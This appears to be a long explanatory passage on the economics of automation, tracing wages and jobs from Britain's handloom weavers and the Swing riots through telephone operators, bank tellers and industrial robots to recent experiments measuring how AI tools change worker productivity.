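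The second limit comes after firms have finished their burst of investment. Workers' smaller share of income then keeps consumption weak, and the interest rate needed for full employment may fall below zero. Central banks cannot cut rates far below zero, because savers can hold cash instead, so the economy can stay depressed.

Fornaro and Wolf therefore suggest that governments pay part of firms' wage bills, funded by a tax on owners of capital. The subsidy lowers the cost of employing people, which holds down inflation, and raises workers' incomes, which supports spending. Unlike the automation tax, a small subsidy of this kind addresses the lost demand while leaving automation as it is. Fornaro and Wolf do not predict a slump, and they call the size of their assumed AI boom highly speculative.

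A central bank also can't cut interest rates for a single town. In *The Reverse Big Push*, Banerjee and Wang (2026) model a region whose service firms either keep a full team working with AI or let AI do much of the team's work. Workers spend their wages locally, while AI fees leave the region. Suppose a design studio keeps 80 cents of each sales dollar after AI fees if it has a full team and 60 cents if it doesn't, because clients pay more for the team's work. If the full team costs an extra $30,000, it is worth keeping at sales of $200,000, where it adds $40,000, but not at $120,000, where it adds $24,000.

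Since each firm's payroll supports the others' sales, the region can settle in either of two stable states. In one, all firms keep their teams, and sales stay high enough to pay for them. In the other, all firms cut their teams, and sales stay too low for any one firm to gain by rebuilding alone, although all would earn more if they rebuilt together. The second state is possible even if the firms are locally owned, because their AI fees still leave the region.

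Banerjee and Wang propose a temporary payment from firms that have automated to firms that keep their teams, which can end once the teams are back. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, by contrast, replacing workers is profitable whatever other firms do, so the tax has to stay until displaced workers' lost income is replaced. So whether support could be temporary depends on whether a firm would still want its staff if other firms kept theirs.

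Neither model has yet been tested on data from real firms. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose looking for industries with many competitors where profits fall during mass layoffs, since cost-cutting technology normally raises profits. They suggest starting with customer support, where thousands of firms are adopting AI at the same time, but acknowledge that displacement is not yet large enough for the effect to show. An ordinary recession could also cause layoffs and lower profits together, so a test would have to compare industries that adopted AI at different speeds.

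## Handloom weavers, farm labourers and wages in the Industrial Revolution

In the models described so far, wages can fall for years while the economy grows. Economists' usual real example is the handloom weavers of Britain's Industrial Revolution, who wove cotton cloth at home until the power loom, driven by water or steam, moved the work into factories. Historians agree that the weavers' pay collapsed, but disagree about how much of the damage machines did and whether British workers in general also fared badly.

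### The rise and fall of the hand loom

Spinning machines at first made handloom weavers better off. According to Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took over 50,000 hours in the early 1700s and about 300 by 1795. The cheap yarn created a need for more weavers. Weaving was easy to learn and cost little to take up, so thousands of people did, including many former spinners. By some accounts, weavers in the good years between 1780 and 1800 earned 40 shillings a week for four days' work.

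Early power looms were hardly faster than hand looms. By the mid-1820s they were up to seven and a half times as fast, and a boy minding two of them could weave up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home. Britain had 2,400 power looms in 1813, 14,150 in 1820 and at least 100,000 in 1833.

A handloom weaver's average weekly pay fell from 240 old pence (£1, or 20 shillings) in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820 and 75 in 1830, according to figures that the statistician George Henry Wood compiled in 1910. Acemoglu and Johnson estimate that, adjusted for prices, weavers' pay more than halved between 1806 and 1820, to about a quarter of its level in the best years. Near the Lancashire town of Colne, a family of six could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814 and 12 shillings in 1833. After loom repairs, rent and similar costs, the money left for food and clothing fell from about 47 shillings to under 8.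 These families suffered deprivation even though they had work throughout.

The averages are rough. Merchants paid by the piece, and as rates fell, weavers worked longer, perhaps 14 to 16 hours a day by the 1830s, so their hourly pay fell even further. Some of the evidence comes from weavers petitioning Parliament, who had reason to stress their troubles, but unsympathetic witnesses described the same decline.

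The trade took decades to die, as Wood's employment figures show.

| Year | Handloom weavers | Cotton factory workers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 90,000 | 274,000 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 126,000 | 366,000 |
| 1831 | 240,000 | 187,000 | 427,000 |
| 1839 | 135,000 | 259,000 | 394,000 |
| 1850 | 40,000 | 331,000 | 371,000 |
| 1862 | 3,000 | 452,000 | 455,000 |

Given these dates, the power loom is unlikely to have caused the whole fall in pay. Average pay across the cotton industry dropped from 200 pence a week in 1806 to 150 in 1815. Factory pay barely changed, so most of that drop came from the hand weavers. Yet factories employed only about 3,000 weavers in 1813, so something else must have started the decline. The most likely cause is that newcomers kept entering a trade that was open to almost anyone, and the long war with France may have contributed. The power loom then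 kept pay from recovering. The historian E. H. Hunt, whom Acemoglu and Johnson cite, also dates the loom's decisive effect to after 1820.

### Why weavers stayed

Some historians stress independence as a reason handloom weavers stayed in the trade. A weaver at home chose his own hours and worked alongside his wife and children, while a factory worker had to obey a foreman and keep fixed hours. David Landes attributed the trade's slow decline to the obstinacy of men who would not give up that freedom for better pay, and Eric Hobsbawm thought that tens of thousands accepted starvation wages for the same reason.

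Weavers' refusal to take factory work can't be the main explanation before the 1820s, because there were so few factory jobs to take. In 1820 cotton factories had about 11,000 weaving jobs, while there were 240,000 handloom weavers. Machines already did most of the spinning, and no other industry in Lancashire was booming. Duncan Bythell, whose 1969 history of the weavers is still a standard source, found that few people left the trade until factory work of all kinds expanded in the 1820s. Even then, mill owners preferred women and children, who cost less and were easier to control, and who made up most of the early factory workforce. A father could therefore stay at his loom while his wife or children worked in a factory. John Lyons's 1989 study of Lancashire weaving families describes how households adapted to falling pay.

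Once power looms were common, a hand weaver could not charge more for a yard of cloth than the factory did, so each improvement to the loom lowered the weaver's wage. Korinek and Suh's model predicts that wages are set this way for people who do the same tasks as machines.

Between 1811 and 1816 some workers, known as Luddites after a mythical leader called Ned Ludd, smashed stocking frames in Nottinghamshire, cloth-finishing machines in Yorkshire and power looms in Lancashire. Many of the Nottinghamshire knitters objected less to new machinery than to employers who used existing frames to make shoddy goods at lower rates of pay. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812. Workers had few peaceful ways to press their case, since fewer than one man in ten could vote and the law forbade them to bargain collectively. In 1819 troops broke up a meeting in Manchester of perhaps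 60,000 people, many of them weavers, who were demanding political reform.

The weavers' decline may also have changed economic theory. David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. In 1821 he argued the opposite in a new chapter of his main book, and wrote in a letter that if machines could do all the work, nobody would need workers. Acemoglu and Johnson think the evidence of workers' low pay that he saw in Parliament persuaded him, though no document proves it.

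### The Engels' pause

Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, argues that most workers gained little, not only the few hundred thousand weavers. Using the historian Charles Feinstein's wage index, he finds that real wages rose by only 12% between 1780 and 1840, while output per worker rose by 46%. He named this period of slow wage growth after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in an 1845 book. Wages then grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123% between 1840 and 1900 while output per worker rose by 90%.

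Allen explains the pause by a shortage of capital. In his model, better technology has the same effect as adding workers, and therefore increases the need for machines, buildings and housing. Labour is a very poor substitute for these (the elasticity of substitution is about 0.2), so capital becomes scarce and profitable, and wages lag behind. Over the first half of the century, the rate of profit roughly doubled, to about 20%.

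High profits eventually ended the capital shortage. Workers saved almost nothing, but owners of capital saved about a fifth of their profits, so investment rose from 6% of national income in 1760 to about 11% in the 1830s. By mid-century there was enough capital to match the new technology, and wages began to rise with output. Similarly, in the simple task model with scarce capital, automation lowers the wage until firms have built more machines.

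Allen set the model's parameters using only the division of income in 1770 and 1860, and the model reproduced the timing of the changes in between. This is a fair test, but it covers only one country's history.

Other historians doubt that there was much of a pause to explain. The size of the gap depends heavily on the wage series.

| Source of the wage series | Rise in real wages, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
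| Feinstein | 12% |
| Allen, with his own price index | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |

Gregory Clark's figure would mean that wages fully kept pace with output. He and Feinstein agree closely on money wages but disagree about prices, above all about bread. Clark at first assumed that bread and flour took up 18.5% of a working family's budget, while Feinstein assumed about 30%. Clark's estimate rested partly on a political pamphlet from 1734. He later moved close to Feinstein's share but kept his own series for the price of bread. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf used the pay of people hired by the year, which avoids guessing how many days a day labourer found work.

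All the price indices show flat real wages up to 1815, so the dispute is about the next 25 years. Men's wages alone, even if measured perfectly, would be incomplete evidence about deprivation, because families also relied on what women and children earned. Humphries documented a surge in child labour among children born between 1791 and 1850. A family that sent an eight-year-old to the mill might have kept up its income, but it would still have been worse off.

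Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes the claim that profits grew at workers' expense. He finds that between 1770 and 1840 output per worker rose by 44%, while wages rose by 27% measured against the prices of what workers bought and by 40% measured against the prices of what the country produced. The two measures differ because factory goods such as cloth were getting much cheaper while food was not. Employers were therefore paying workers nearly as large a share of output as before, even though workers' purchasing power grew slowly. By this reckoning, the labour share rose slightly, from 56% in 1800 to 59% in 1840. Profits did take a growing share of income, but at the expense of landowners.

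Crafts's method is the right one for measuring the labour share, and Allen did not have the price data to use it. Crafts's result would have been little comfort to workers, whose living standards depended on the price of bread. But it weakens the pause as a precedent for AI, because people fear that AI will shift income from workers to the owners of machines, and Crafts's figures show no such shift during the pause.

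### Machines, war, bread and population

Britain was at war with France for most of 1793 to 1815, and war and bad harvests drove up food prices. The Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, kept them high from 1815 to 1846. Allen leaves these events out because his model tracks wages well without them. But the model has only one product, so it cannot represent bread getting more expensive while cloth gets cheaper, and its good fit is weak evidence that food prices didn't matter.

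Population growth probably mattered more. It rose from about 0.4% a year before 1770 to 1.1% a year over the next half-century. When Allen reruns his model without that growth, wages keep pace with output. Crafts estimates, from how population growth affected wages in earlier centuries, that the increase would have cut real wages by about 25% by 1820. Wages actually rose by 12%, so industry may have prevented a fall. Allen replies that population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages rose strongly, and attributes the difference to the supply of capital.

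There were also too few machines to hold down wages across the whole country. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13.4% of workers. Crafts estimates that steam added 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1800 and 1830. National wage stagnation therefore seems to have come mostly from fast population growth, expensive food and slow progress in the rest of the economy. The evidence that machines ruined particular groups of workers is much stronger.

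### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Farm labourers provide the cleanest test. Threshing, or beating grain out of its husks with a hand flail, supplied up to half of a rural labourer's winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine raised output per worker about fivefold, and a water-powered one about tenfold. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to destroy the machines, and unrest spread to 45 counties in the name of an imaginary "Captain Swing". More than 3,000 incidents, including arson and looting, took place before the army put the rising down. A special commission passed 252 death sentences.

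In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) studied 9,674 parishes in England and Wales. They located threshing machines using official surveys of agriculture and advertisements in 60 regional newspapers, such as those for farms sold with a machine. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a machine and 13.6% of parishes without one.

That comparison could mislead if farmers avoided buying machines where labourers were already angry, or if some other feature of a parish made both machines and riots more common. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different amounts of heavy clay soil. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Clay should affect riots only by making the machines less common, and they show that parishes with more clay were similar to others in population, occupations and levels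 of unrest before 1830. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines and fewer riots.

The soil method gives about 6.5 extra riots for each recorded machine, against fewer than 0.4 in the simple comparison. The larger number is not believable as an average, because multiplying it by the number of recorded machines per parish gives 0.4 riots per parish, more than the 0.31 that took place. This is partly because most machines did not appear in the newspapers. Of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked a thresher, only 36 had an advertisement mentioning one. The study is good evidence that machines caused riots, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how many.

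Caprettini and Voth's evidence on hardship is thinner and comes from 1834 unemployment returns for about 600 parishes. They report winter unemployment of 7.6% where machines had spread and 5.5% elsewhere. These figures are probably the rise from summer to winter, since their table puts average winter unemployment at 12.8%. Either way, the gap is about two percentage points, and the machines made no difference in summer.

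The effects also depended on whether labourers had another job within reach or another source of income. The link between machines and riots was about three times as strong in parishes far from manufacturing towns as in parishes near them. It was also stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to graze a cow or a few sheep.

### Poor relief

Labourers and weavers who could not support themselves could ask their parish for help. Under the Poor Laws, each parish taxed local property to pay for this, and some topped up low wages when bread was expensive. In the 1,251 parishes for which Caprettini and Voth have figures, spending on relief in 1803 averaged about 14 shillings per inhabitant. If one inhabitant in ten received relief, that would be less than 3 shillings a week each, compared with the 9 to 10 shillings a week a farm labourer earned in full work.

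Parliament then made relief harder to get. The Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834 grouped parishes into unions with shared workhouses. Its designers wanted able-bodied people to receive help only inside a workhouse, where conditions would be worse than those of the poorest independent labourer. A weaver who accepted would have had to leave his home and loom. In practice, many unions, especially in the industrial north, kept giving small sums to people in their own homes. Still, the reform came when Britain had about 200,000 handloom weavers and their pay was near its lowest.

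### Factory cloth and the jobs it created

The power loom eventually created many jobs. In *AI and Jobs: The Role of Demand*, Bessen (2018) studies the American cotton cloth industry, where factories began using power looms in 1814. Over the nineteenth century, output per worker rose almost 30-fold, but Americans bought 100 times as much cloth, so the industry needed roughly three times as much labour.

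Bessen's explanation is that people value some uses of cloth much more than others. When cloth was expensive, each member of a family might own one set of clothes. As the price fell, they bought a second set, then curtains, until they had all the cloth they wanted. He estimates that the price elasticity of demand was 2.13 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995. Halving both the price and the labour needed per yard would more than double employment at the 1810 elasticity, but cut it almost in half at the 1995 one. American mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though imports caused some of the later losses. He finds the same pattern in steel and cars.

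These elasticities come from a curve fitted to two centuries of data, and the curve shows that demand was bound to run out eventually. A mill owner in 1850 would have found it much harder to say when. Firms selling legal advice or software today face the same difficulty, because nobody has yet seen how much customers would buy at a tenth of the price.

Factory weaving also took skill. Bessen (2008), in *More Machines or Better Machines?*, finds that much of the saving in labour came from what factory weavers learned, not from new inventions. Years of handloom experience may have been of little use in the factories, since they trained women and children instead.

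In Britain, too, the factories created about as many jobs as were lost. The cotton industry employed 366,000 people in 1820 and 371,000 in 1850, after some 200,000 handloom jobs had disappeared. But a factory worker in 1820 earned 124 pence a week, about half of what a hand weaver had earned in 1806, and many of the new workers were the weavers' wives and children or people from outside their families.

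Historians still disagree about what spread the gains more widely. Allen credits the build-up of capital. Acemoglu and Johnson point to new tasks in railways, engineering and clerical work, mostly after 1850, along with trade unions and wider voting rights. Crafts sees new kinds of work arriving earlier, since the share of families in lower-middle-class occupations rose from 8.6% in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846. A weaver who was 25 in 1806 would have been 59 in 1840, around when real wages began their long rise, so the large and lasting gains came too late for him. Similarly, even if a forecast that AI will eventually raise average pay proves accurate, we could not infer from it how the people AI displaces will live in the meantime.

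## Farm machines, telephone exchanges, computers and robots since 1900

American farm workers lost work on a far larger scale than Britain's handloom weavers, but most of them, or their children, had better-paid work to go to. Agriculture employed 41% of American workers in 1900 and about 2% in 2000, according to Dimitri, Effland and Conklin (2005) in *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy*. Tractors, combine harvesters, better seeds and fertiliser let each farmer grow far more food. Americans did not eat that much more as food got cheaper, so farms needed fewer people.

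Hired hands, tenants and sharecroppers, who farmed someone else's land for part of the crop, bore most of the loss. In the cotton South, machines picked less than a tenth of the crop in 1950 and nearly all of it by 1970. The federal government had also contributed to the loss in the 1930s by paying landowners to plant less cotton, and many of them evicted their tenants. Factory jobs then drew people off the land, which gave landowners another reason to buy machines.

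About five million Black southerners moved to the North and West between 1940 and 1970. Factory jobs there usually paid much more than farm labour, though the newcomers faced high rents and discrimination in hiring. Much of the wider decline in farm employment happened as farmers retired and their children took other jobs. People who stayed in rural counties with no other large employer gained the least.

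### Leontief's horses

Horses did not find new work when machines replaced them. Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2015), in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, report that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to 21 million. Railways added to the demand, because horses hauled goods to and from the stations. By 1960 only 3 million were left.

Early tractors could plough but were too clumsy to weed between rows of growing maize or cotton, and that one essential job was enough for many farmers to keep their horses. From the mid-1920s manufacturers sold tractors that could also weed, and farmers stopped breeding horses that no longer had essential work to do.

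Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973, thought computers might replace human workers as tractors had replaced horses, a comparison he made in *National Perspective* (1983). In another essay of that period he wrote that smaller rations of oats could have delayed the horses' replacement, but only until tractors improved. On this view, lower wages would delay the replacement of workers only briefly.

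The usual replies are that people, unlike horses, own property, vote, learn new tasks and are the economy's customers. Property gives displaced workers an income only in proportion to what they own, which for most is little. Votes can produce taxes and benefits, but only if governments act. People can be customers only if they have money to spend, so if wages disappeared, their spending would depend on property and benefits.

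Of these replies, only learning new tasks protects wages themselves. Unlike a horse, a farmhand could become a welder. But this works only while there are tasks that machines cannot do more cheaply, and Leontief doubted that this would remain true.

### Telephone operators

In 1920, an operator connected each local call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. About 2% of American working women did this job, most of them young, white and American-born. That is about the same as the share of all US workers who are now cashiers or customer service staff. Telephone companies automated the job with machines that made the connection when callers dialled the number themselves. The change was so abrupt that economists can date it city by city.

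Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used company archives and some 26,000 newspaper pages to find out when each city switched to automatic telephone exchanges. They focused on about 2,850 cities of up to 100,000 people, of which 261 switched by 1940, usually all at once. The timing was partly accidental. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, 15 years before Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away. They compared each city before and after its switch with cities that had not switched, and adjusted for bigger cities tending to switch first. The number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80% almost immediately after a switch.

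Tracking the women who already worked as operators was harder, because most women changed their names when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that genealogists had built online to follow them. They compared operators with working women of similar age and family circumstances in the same neighbourhoods. Ten years later, operators in cities that had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone company operators, a drop of about a third.

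The switch hurt operators aged 26 or over most, making them about 7 percentage points less likely to have any paid work a decade later. It moved operators of all ages who kept working into occupations that paid roughly 5% less. That figure uses the typical pay of each occupation, so it leaves out pay cuts within an occupation and time spent out of work. A government survey from the time found that 51 of 78 displaced operators in two cities were in work a year later, though many had been unemployed in between or earned less than before.

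Young women who reached working age after the switch did better. Their estimated employment rate did not fall, although the switch eliminated operator jobs for about 0.7% of all women aged 16 to 25. The estimate is rough, and its 95% confidence interval includes a fall in employment as large as the loss of operator jobs. Some young women became typists and secretaries, who earned about as much as operators, and others became waitresses, who earned less. The youngest, aged 16 to 20, were more likely to work in restaurants, and the switch lowered the typical pay of their occupations by about 2%.

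Most of the extra secretarial work appeared in local industries that had not employed secretaries or typists before. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that employers found new uses for workers who had become available. They give the example of the medical stenographer, a job title that first appeared in this period. The replacement jobs did not come from cheaper or quicker calls. Telephone companies generally raised their rates after the switch, and dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half a year for each telephone.

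In his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, John Maynard Keynes popularised a name for the fear that such jobs would not appear. He used *technological unemployment* to mean that ways of saving labour arrive faster than new uses for it, and he expected it to be temporary. Telephone automation supports him only conditionally. In cities where the Great Depression hit hardest, employment among young women did fall after the switch to automation, so the same machine did more harm where employers had little reason to hire.

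Automation was also slower across the country than it looked in any one city. Inventors had built automatic switches by the early 1890s, but AT&T (the dominant telephone company) began using them only in 1919 and converted its last exchange in 1978. In a separate paper, Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the delay to the links between switching and nearly everything else the company did, which meant AT&T had to reorganise much of its business before it could automate one narrow task.

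### Cash machines and bank tellers

Bank tellers are a popular counterexample to fears about automation. James Bessen found that US banks installed about 300,000 more cash machines between 1995 and 2010, yet the number of tellers did not collapse. Between 1988 and 2004 the average city branch cut its tellers from 20 to 13. This made branches cheaper to run, which encouraged banks to open more, and the number of city branches rose by 43%. Together, these changes imply that the number of tellers in city branches fell by about 7%, instead of the 35% it would have fallen had the number of branches not changed.

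Cash machines were one reason banks opened new branches, and another was that states and Congress were lifting limits on where they could open them. Bank staff also moved from handling cash to selling credit cards, loans and investments, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2024), a technology commentator.

The number of tellers in the United States later fell, from more than half a million around 2010 to about 350,000 in 2023, so economists who looked only at data up to 2010 would have thought the job was safe. Customers who bank by phone rarely need a branch, so banks no longer gain by opening more.

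### Computers and middle-paid jobs

Office software and computer-controlled machinery took over work that programmers could reduce to rules, such as payroll, filing, stock records and repetitive factory jobs. Much of this work paid middling wages. David Autor calculated in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015) that middle-paid occupations in sales, offices and factories fell from 60% of US employment in 1979 to 46% in 2012. Well-paid professional jobs and low-paid service jobs grew.

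Acemoglu and Restrepo's comparison of 500 groups of workers links this shift to pay. Their relative figures, given earlier, don't show whether anyone's pay fell, but Autor's lecture slides on their results, *Skills, Tasks, and Technologies (Part 2)* (2026), give the absolute figures. Between 1980 and 2016, real hourly wages fell by 12% in the fifth of groups that lost the most tasks to automation, and rose by about 26% in the groups that lost the fewest.

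Most of the workers who lost out had not been to college. Between 1950 and 1980, real wages grew by about 50% in all the groups, including those that automation later hit, so a long-running decline of particular groups is unlikely to explain the losses. Other changes after 1980, such as weaker unions and more imports, are harder to rule out, although Acemoglu and Restrepo found that allowing for them did not weaken the link between automation and falling labour shares across industries.

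Displaced workers also competed with people whose tasks had not been automated. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, automation would have narrowed the pay gap between men and women by 6% if displaced men had not competed with women for work. Because they did, it narrowed the gap by only 2%.

None of this produced mass unemployment. The US unemployment rate was 7.1% in 1980 and 4.9% in 2016. Workers without degrees mostly found other jobs, but their pay suffered.

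### Industrial robots

Factories have used industrial robots, programmable arms that weld, paint and lift, in large numbers since the 1990s. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 local areas of the United States between 1990 and 2007, some of which depended on industries that were installing many robots, such as car making. To separate the effect of robots from that of local conditions, they predicted each area's exposure to robots from how fast the same industries were installing them in Europe.

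Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42% nationally. If 60% of people work, a thousand workers come from a population of about 1,670, so each robot eliminated about 3.3 jobs. Comparing areas directly gave effects nearly twice as large, but Acemoglu and Restrepo reduced the estimates because areas that install robots sell cheaper goods to the rest of the country, which creates jobs there. The national figures are less certain than the local ones because this correction depends on their model. By 2007, robots had eliminated about 400,000 jobs, a severe loss for some car towns but a small part of the national workforce.

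Economists who repeated the exercise elsewhere did not agree:

- **Six EU countries.** Chiacchio, Petropoulos and Pichler (2018), in *The Impact of Industrial Robots on EU Employment and Wages*, found a similar fall in employment but no clear effect on wages.
- **Germany.** Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, found that new service jobs made up for all the factory jobs lost. Existing workers mostly stayed with their employers and took on new tasks, while young people found fewer openings.
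- **Japan.** Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, in *Robots and Employment*, found that falling robot prices led to more robots and more jobs.
- **Seventeen countries together.** Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at Work*, found higher productivity and no significant fall in total employment, but a smaller share of work for the low-skilled.

The disagreement probably comes partly from differences between countries. A country that exports cars can sell more of them when robots cut the cost, and German works councils make it harder to dismiss staff. It also comes from method, since some of these economists compared towns and others compared industries. In his review of the field, Restrepo concludes that the evidence broadly supports the view that automation displaces workers, but that economists still need better measures of automation. The German result resembles the payroll evidence on AI,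 in which jobs have so far been lost mostly because firms advertise fewer openings.

### New work since 1940

New kinds of work have repeatedly made up for jobs lost to machines, but new work is difficult to measure. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) compared editions, from 1930 to 2018, of the index that US Census staff use to classify the job descriptions people write on their forms. Each edition contains about 30,000 job titles. They discarded new titles that merely reworded old ones and treated the rest as new work. Census staff added "airplane designer" in the 1950 edition, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "wind turbine technician" in 2010.

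By one estimate, about 60% of American workers in 2018 had jobs whose titles appeared after 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% among production workers.

The 60% is probably too high. The Census does not publish how many people hold each title, so the estimate assumes that new titles have as many workers as old ones in the same occupation. Autor and colleagues checked this against full records from 1940 and found that employment in new titles did not rise as fast as the number of new titles. Some new titles describe old work, such as "sommelier", which Census staff added only in 2010. The Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* (2026) reports that the same economists later used people's own job descriptions and found that 18% of workers between 2011 and 2023 had jobs introduced since 1970. That figure is more reliable, though it covers a different period.

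Between 1940 and 1980, much new work was in offices and factories, at middling pay. After 1980, it shifted to well-paid professions and, for people without degrees, to low-paid personal and health services. Workers under 30 and people with more education are the most likely to get new work, so a 55-year-old whose job disappears is less likely to benefit than a younger worker. New jobs pay more than similar old ones, but the Stone Center reports that this premium shrinks as more people learn the skills.

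Autor and colleagues compared the text of US patents with descriptions of jobs to see what role inventions played. They counted a patent as automating if it resembled the tasks workers did, as with a mail-processing machine. Patents that resembled what an occupation produced, such as a method of strengthening fingernails, were counted as *augmenting*, meaning likely to create demand for the occupation's work. New job titles followed augmenting patents but not automating ones.

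They then estimated how a 10% rise in each kind of patent changed an occupation's employment growth over a decade.

| Period | 10% more augmenting patents | 10% more automating patents |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | +0.52% | −0.28% |
| 1980–2018 | +0.28% | −0.51% |

These figures suggest that displacement has sped up and the creation of work has slowed. But the estimate for automation before 1980 is so imprecise that the true effect could have been zero or as large as the later one. Autor and colleagues say their measures are too new to settle whether automation is accelerating. The fall in pay for less educated workers after 1980 fits the pattern but doesn't prove it.

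Governments as well as inventors can create new work. During the Second World War, the US government built large factories in particular counties. By 1950, workers in those counties were slightly more likely (by 0.35 percentage points) to have new kinds of jobs than workers in similar counties. There had been no difference before the war.

### The tasks that machines left

In all these cases, machines took over some of people's tasks and left others. Dial exchanges connected local calls, but telephone companies still needed operators for long-distance calls, directory enquiries and emergencies. Robots weld car bodies, and people maintain the robots. Workers who lost all their old tasks could still move to a job the new machine couldn't do. For example, people who would have become telephone operators learned to type instead.

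AI could weaken that second escape route even without full automation. Someone who leaves customer support to become a bookkeeper or a secretary may find that her new employer is installing the same AI model. Restrepo notes that early textile machines replaced skilled craftsmen, whereas robots and software hurt workers in middle-paid jobs. But each of these earlier technologies could do only a limited range of work, so the workers it displaced had time to adjust and other jobs to move to.

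These histories are therefore good evidence about how workers fare while machines can do part of the work, but weak evidence about full automation, when machines could also do any new task from the first day. The horse is the only worker here whose important tasks all went to machines. Demand for horses had risen for sixty years by 1900, so an economist at the time would have had little reason to expect the decline that followed.

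## Experiments that give workers AI, and tests of AI working alone

Economists could judge the effects of the power loom and the dial telephone only decades after they arrived, but researchers can run experiments on AI while firms are still deciding how to use it. *Worker experiments* measure how much AI helps a person by comparing how much workers get done with and without an AI tool. Researchers either assign the tool at random or study a firm that introduces it in stages. *Solo tests* measure how much work AI might take over. An AI model does a piece of paid work alone, and experts compare the result with a professional's.

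### Support, writing and consulting

In the best-known staged experiment, a software firm gave its support agents an AI assistant at different times, so Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. Novices gained about twice as much from it as the average agent. According to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a literature review, the tool also made agents less likely to quit.

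Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023), in *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, gave 453 college-educated professionals short writing tasks from their occupations, such as press releases and delicate emails. The half randomly given access to ChatGPT took 40% less time on average, and graders who did not know who had used it rated their work 18% higher. People who had written poorly on an earlier task without ChatGPT gained most, so the gap between weak and strong writers narrowed.

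In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On 18 tasks suited to AI, such as thinking up and marketing a new product, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated over 40% better. Consultants who had scored below average beforehand improved by 43%, and the rest by 17%. On a business problem that the researchers expected GPT-4 to get wrong, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer, because many trusted a plausible but mistaken analysis.

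All three studies used models from 2023 or earlier, so their averages are out of date as estimates of what AI adds now. Those averages were also relatively high for their time. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report gains of 20% to 60% in controlled trials but 15% to 30% in real workplaces, and generally smaller gains where researchers only observed a firm introducing AI. Over 70% of the experiments they reviewed used simple, well-defined tasks. On complex tasks, they found no consistent pattern in whether beginners or experts gain more.

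### Programmers

Trials with programmers gave conflicting results. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), researchers gave 96 Google engineers the same assignment, and those with AI were about 21% faster. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a US non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, found that developers were slower with AI.

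METR's 16 programmers chose 246 tasks from software projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, a random draw decided whether the programmer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. They knew their code well, which left AI less to contribute than it had for the Google engineers, whose assignment was unfamiliar. The trial is a strong reason to distrust surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them.

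The slowdown did not reappear in a second trial, which METR (2026) began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers took 4% less. Both 95% confidence intervals include zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the newcomers.

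METR thinks that the true saving was larger, because by then many programmers disliked working without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks that they did not want to risk doing without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. If half of a programmer's tasks are like that and the other half take 8 hours with AI instead of 10, AI saves two-thirds of her time overall. But if she submits only the second kind, the trial records a saving of 20%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once could not say how long each task had taken.

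A newer design avoids the refusals by giving everybody AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned them to use Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This gain is relative to Opus 4.6, and the pilot did not measure how much Opus 4.6 helped compared with working without AI. The task suits AI unusually well, because a computer can time the program after every change.

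Workers' own estimates have risen too. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents said AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest figures of any group.

### What a beginner's gain means for jobs

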